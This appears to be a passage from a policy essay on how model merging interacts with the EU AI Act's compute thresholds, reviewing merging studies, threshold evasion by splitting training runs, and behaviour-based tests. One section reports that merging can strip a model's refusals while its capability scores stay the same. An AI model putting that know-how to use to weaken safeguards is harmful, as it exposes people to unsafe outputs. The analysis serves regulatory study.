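The agreement is probably a coincidence. The figure for one expert is an average over all nine, most of which had trained on a different subject from the one tested, so it is a weak starting point. The gains from merging also level off much sooner than the gains from training. With Wang and colleagues' fitted constants for algebra at 32 billion parameters, the loss is 0.254 for one expert, 0.232 for two and 0.213 for nine, and it cannot fall below 0.207. If the formula held for 90 experts, the summed compute would be ten times higher than for nine, but the loss would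 fall by only 2.4%, whereas ten times the training compute should lower it by 11%.

Wang and colleagues also report that merging performs nearly as well as fine-tuning one model on all the subjects together, and uses negligible chip time. That comparison presumably leaves out the time spent training the experts. *MergeBench* (2025), a set of tests for merged specialists, points out that training several specialists takes about as much compute as training one model on all their tasks. The single model is generally better at those tasks if they don't conflict and the developer can balance the data. Merging works better where data is scarce or unbalanced, as in safety training or work with many languages. So a merged model usually performs somewhat worse than a single model with the same training compute, when each operation is counted once.

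Other results show how much ability a merge can lose. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a model that makes decisions instead of writing text, averaging two specialists kept 75% of the gains from specialising, averaging three kept 61%, and averaging four kept 52%. Simple dilution would leave only a half, a third and a quarter, but none of the nine merging recipes met the study's standard for success. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged 25 groups of models fine-tuned on different tasks. In two-thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models throughout.

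Some abilities don't combine when models are merged. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes merging a model that answers briefly with one that reasons at length first, to produce a model that could switch between the two styles on request. The merged model ended up using only one. Merging worked much better when each parent had trained on a mixture of both goals.

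Results are more favourable for public fine-tuned models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* reports that merging them often produces a model that beats both the base model and the best parent on general tests. The successful methods kept the weights close to the base model's, while methods that moved them far away damaged existing abilities.

Even a success can owe little to the merge. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes four copies of one model, each trained for a few hundred steps on different data and then averaged. The average beat the best copy on four of these five tests:

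| Test | Before branching | Best of the four copies | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 65.77 | 67.04 | 67.58 |
| BoolQ | 71.28 | 78.47 | 76.82 |
| PIQA | 75.57 | 76.50 | 76.55 |
| SIQA | 47.29 | 50.97 | 51.23 |
| TriviaQA | 36.61 | 40.07 | 40.18 |

Different copies were best on different tests. The merged model averaged 62.5 across all five tests, and the best single copy averaged 62.4. The report doesn't compare the merged model with one copy trained on all four sets of data, so it can't show whether training separate branches was a good use of the compute.

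Evolutionary merging produced the clearest case of a new combination of abilities. The merge that Akiba and colleagues found by search solved more mathematics problems in Japanese than any parent fine-tuned on the search problems. It also beat a merge of the same parents that used common settings, although both merges have the same total compute under every counting method, apart from the tiny amount used for the search. The test somewhat favors the searched merge because the search problems and the final problems came from the same collection.

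TNG's R1T2, by contrast, scored below its strongest parent in mathematics and science. A merge of fine-tuned models usually performs close to its best parent, sometimes a little better and sometimes far worse. Counting only the largest parent's compute fits this pattern best. Counting each training operation once fits nearly as well, because fine-tuning normally adds little compute. Summing the parents' compute gives a figure that is far too high, and counting only new training gives zero, which doesn't help predict performance.

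### Checkpoints from one training run

Averaging checkpoints is mainly a substitute for the last stage of training. Developers usually finish a run by reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, so that the weights settle. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared this with merging. Two copies of a model each received 250 billion more tokens of training, one at a constant learning rate and the other at a falling rate. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy outperformed the falling-rate copy at first and later matched it.

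This is close to the ideal test, because both models used the same compute. The merged model performed like one from a well-finished single run, and nothing suggests that it matched a model trained for twice as long. *WSM* (2025) explains this mathematically by showing that a suitable average of checkpoints approximates the effect of a falling learning rate.

Developers now merge checkpoints in large training runs. The base version of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), trained on 25 trillion tokens, was an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens, or 2% of the run. The advantage of merging narrowed once the learning rate began to fall. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges of late checkpoints and found that the advantage disappeared for English. The best equal-weight average scored 0.4396 on a measure of English loss, slightly worse than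 the best single checkpoint's 0.4390. German improved a little.

The summed count for such an average is at least about twice the run's compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' curve, that much extra compute should lower the loss by 3.4% or more, but the loss rose by 0.1%. These models perform like models trained with the run's compute, which is the figure that both the largest-parent and each-operation-once counts give.

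### Experts trained separately from a common start

Li and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to counting compute. They used half of a fixed amount of compute to train a base model on eight kinds of text, such as legal opinions and web pages. They divided the other half equally among eight copies of that model, each trained on one kind of text. For comparison, they used the full amount to train one ordinary model of the same size.

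The table gives their results as perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| | 125 million parameters | 350 million | 750 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained with the whole budget | 19.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the eight experts | 47.4 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
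| The most suitable expert for each kind of text | 18.0 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| A different weighted average for each kind of text | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| All eight experts run together | 17.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

The equal average, which is the ordinary kind of merge, had a higher (worse) perplexity than the single model at every size. It was also worse on eight kinds of text that no expert had trained on, with a perplexity of 19.5 against 18.4 at the largest size. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the merge's perplexity of 18.0, compared with the single model's 14.2, means its loss was about 9% higher. By Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a single model would need only 18% of the budget to reach that loss, whereas each expert was trained with 56% (the shared half plus a sixteenth). The estimate is rough, because the curve comes from other data and assumes well-chosen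 model sizes, but it suggests that this merge performed worse than even the largest-parent count implies.

The weighted averages beat the single model, but they are not one merged model, because Li and colleagues chose new weights for each kind of text, using a sample of it. At 1.3 billion parameters, picking the right expert without any averaging gave half of the improvement. Someone who knows in advance what a model is for can therefore get better performance from separate experts than from one general model trained with the same compute, and a compute count would not reflect this difference.

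Li and colleagues also report that a collection of 64 experts matched a single model trained with 2.5 times as much chip time. They got that result by running several experts together and combining their predictions, so it is weak evidence about averaging the experts' weights. The collection had 22.4 billion parameters in total, compared with 1.3 billion for the single model.

Later work mostly took this other route. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trains experts separately, combines them into one mixture-of-experts model and then trains the result further. A related method, FlexOlmo, freezes the shared layers while each expert trains, so that the parts fit together afterwards. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the approach to fine-tuning. It also explains that one continuous run isn't always better, because training a model on several subjects in turn can erase what it learned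 in earlier stages. These mixtures keep each expert's specialised layers intact, so their success doesn't show that averaging the experts' weights would retain as much.

### Independently trained models

Simply averaging the parents' weights usually fails when the parents have no common training. Song and Zheng describe the typical result as a catastrophic loss of performance, even when both parents are equally accurate. When Li and colleagues skipped the shared training phase, their averaged experts had perplexities in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights.

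Matching the parents' internal units before merging helps, but only partly. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) reports that this matching lowers the rise in loss between two separately trained language models. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) applied matching to experts whose base models had been pre-trained independently on the same data, and the merged model's internal representations still differed from those of the experts. According to the survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024), results get worse as the parents' training data become less alike.

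The best result is for image recognition. *Vanishing Feature* (2024) describes how researchers aligned and averaged networks trained independently on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and obtained a model comparable to its parents, though they needed unusually wide networks. Because the merged model only equalled its parents, it corresponds to a model trained with C, the compute used for one parent.

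Counting each operation once is easiest when the parent models are unrelated, because their totals can simply be added, but this is also when the count is least informative about the merged model's performance. Two unrelated models of 6×10^24 FLOP each have a combined count of 1.2×10^25, above the EU's threshold, but averaging their weights may produce an unusable model. Few people would release such a model, so the merges that a regulator sees will perform better than the typical attempt.

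### Whether dividing a run keeps its benefit

These results are relevant to the worry that a company could avoid a threshold by training several smaller models and merging them. Suppose the company wants to use 1.6×10^25 FLOP. If it trains two models from scratch with 8×10^24 each, averaging their weights will probably fail. It would have a better chance if it followed the proportions that Li and colleagues used, with 8×10^24 FLOP for a shared base and 10^24 for each of eight experts. The largest-parent count would then be 9×10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting each operation once would give 1.6×10^25, and the summed count would be 7.2×10^25.

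In the experiment, an equal average made this way was clearly worse than a single run with the full budget. Dividing the data at random didn't work well either. Eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on random portions after a shared phase, got perplexity down to only 17.4, even when they ran together. A company that evaded the threshold this way would lose most of the benefit of the training it paid for, at least in an all-purpose model.

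These results call for caution because the largest single model in the experiment trained for about 48 hours on 128 chips, which is thousands of times less compute than 10^25 FLOP, and Wang and colleagues found that larger models merge more easily. The company could also merge its branches many times during training, which would give them less time to drift apart. None of these experiments rules out that a model merged this way could match one trained with the combined compute, so counting each operation once is still the safer defence against a deliberately divided run.

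### When safety changes and the count doesn't

A merge can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Merging involved no new training, and each merged model had the same largest-parent and each-operation-once counts as its instruction-tuned parent.

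The study argues that such a blend is no more dangerous than the base model, which anyone can already download. That is plausible for knowledge but doesn't follow for everything else. A blend could keep the instruction-following model's usefulness while losing some of its refusals, which could make it riskier than the base.

*AlignMerge* (2025) summarises a finding by Hammoud and colleagues that one unsafe parent can dominate a merged model's safety behaviour while its scores on ordinary tasks barely change. The merging method also matters. *SafeMERGE* (2025) uses merging to restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. With the same kinds of parents, plain averaging worked fairly consistently. TIES, which is meant to reduce interference between parents, improved safety in one case but worsened performance in the others and sometimes made the model more harmful.

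No method of counting compute could reveal these differences. An ordinary capability test may also miss them, since a merged model's results may stay the same even if it behaves less safely.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

An alternative is to test the merged model directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure how much a modified model differs from the original. The study belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as Erben and colleagues' work on compute, and it likewise doesn't state the Commission's position. It could help regulators apply the legal test of significant change, but it doesn't set a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a policy decision.

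Their preferred method gives each model a level in four broad cognitive abilities, based on how difficult the tasks are that it can do. It then adds up the differences:

d = |C_o1 − C_a1| + |C_o2 − C_a2| + |C_o3 − C_a3| + |C_o4 − C_a4|

where C_o stands for the original's levels and C_a for the altered model's. If one modification raises an ability by one level and a later one raises it by another, the total distance is two. This would help with models that people merge in stages, because small steps in the same direction add up.

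The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for agreement by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 60%, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the models always choose the same answers with full confidence. This method can detect narrow changes, but its results depend heavily on the questions used. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability levels for general-purpose models because those capture broad changes.

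Merging isn't among the alterations they discuss, and their formula doesn't distinguish a merge's gains from its losses. Suppose A's levels are (4, 2, 3, 3) and B's are (2, 4, 3, 3). A successful merge might reach (4, 4, 3, 3), and a failed one (2, 2, 3, 3), but each is at a distance of 2 from both parents. That may be acceptable for deciding whether a model is new, but a regulator concerned with risk would need to look at increases separately.

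Comparing the merged model with the better parent on each ability doesn't fully solve this. The successful merge doesn't beat the better parent on any single ability, but it combines two strengths that no parent had together, as the Japanese mathematics model did. The tests would have to include tasks that need both. For changes in safety, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest profiling the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but they leave this for later work.

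*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission to the 2025 consultation, similarly proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It objects that a small modification to a model just under 10^25 FLOP could make its maker responsible for systemic risk, which would discourage minor safety improvements. Summing the parents' compute would make this problem much worse for merging. For example, averaging a model of 6×10^24 FLOP with a safety-tuned copy of itself would bring the total above 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

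The submission cites a precedent in the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under that draft, if a provider had already assessed a model's systemic risk, a model derived from it could avoid a full new assessment if it scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability and no one could reasonably expect the change to create new risks. The submission would require the derived model to score no higher in only most categories of test. That seems too lenient for merges, because a merged model can keep one specialist parent's large gain while scoring lower in other categories.

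### Cost, saturated tests and late results

Testing takes little compute. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions at 500 tokens each takes 7×10^16 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute for training it on 2 trillion tokens. The larger expense is designing good tests, especially for dangerous abilities, and employing people who can interpret them. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that this may be moderately burdensome, but reply that providers could reuse the tests that show whether a model is general-purpose.

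They also suggest cheaper indicators, such as the amount of data used or the size of the change to the weights. A regulator would vary one indicator at a time, measure the effect on ability levels across several models, and adopt the indicator only if it predicted the effect. Merging uses almost no compute or data, so neither would be a useful indicator. Distance from the base model's weights is a better candidate because large movements have been found to damage public merges, but it might mostly identify failed merges. Wang and colleagues can predict the average loss from the number of experts, but individual merges vary around that average, and their test scores vary even more.

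Saturation is harder to deal with. When the best models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable, and the industry submission cites this as a reason not to rely on tests alone. Regulators can replace old questions with harder ones, and grading tasks by difficulty makes it easier to see when a test has become too easy. With merging, a search can also select the candidate that happens to do best on a public test, so a regulator would need questions that the person doing the search hadn't seen.

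The remaining objection is that test results, unlike compute estimates, are available only after training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy study of AI systems rather than models, stresses that companies must be able to anticipate which changes will bring new duties. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given modification will change a model's behaviour.

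This objection has less force when someone merges finished models. The parents already exist and averaging them is quick, so the maker can test the result before deciding whether to release it. The test has to come before publication, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. The objection has more force when a company plans to train large branches and merge them later, because an early compute estimate gives the regulator a warning before there is a merged model to test.
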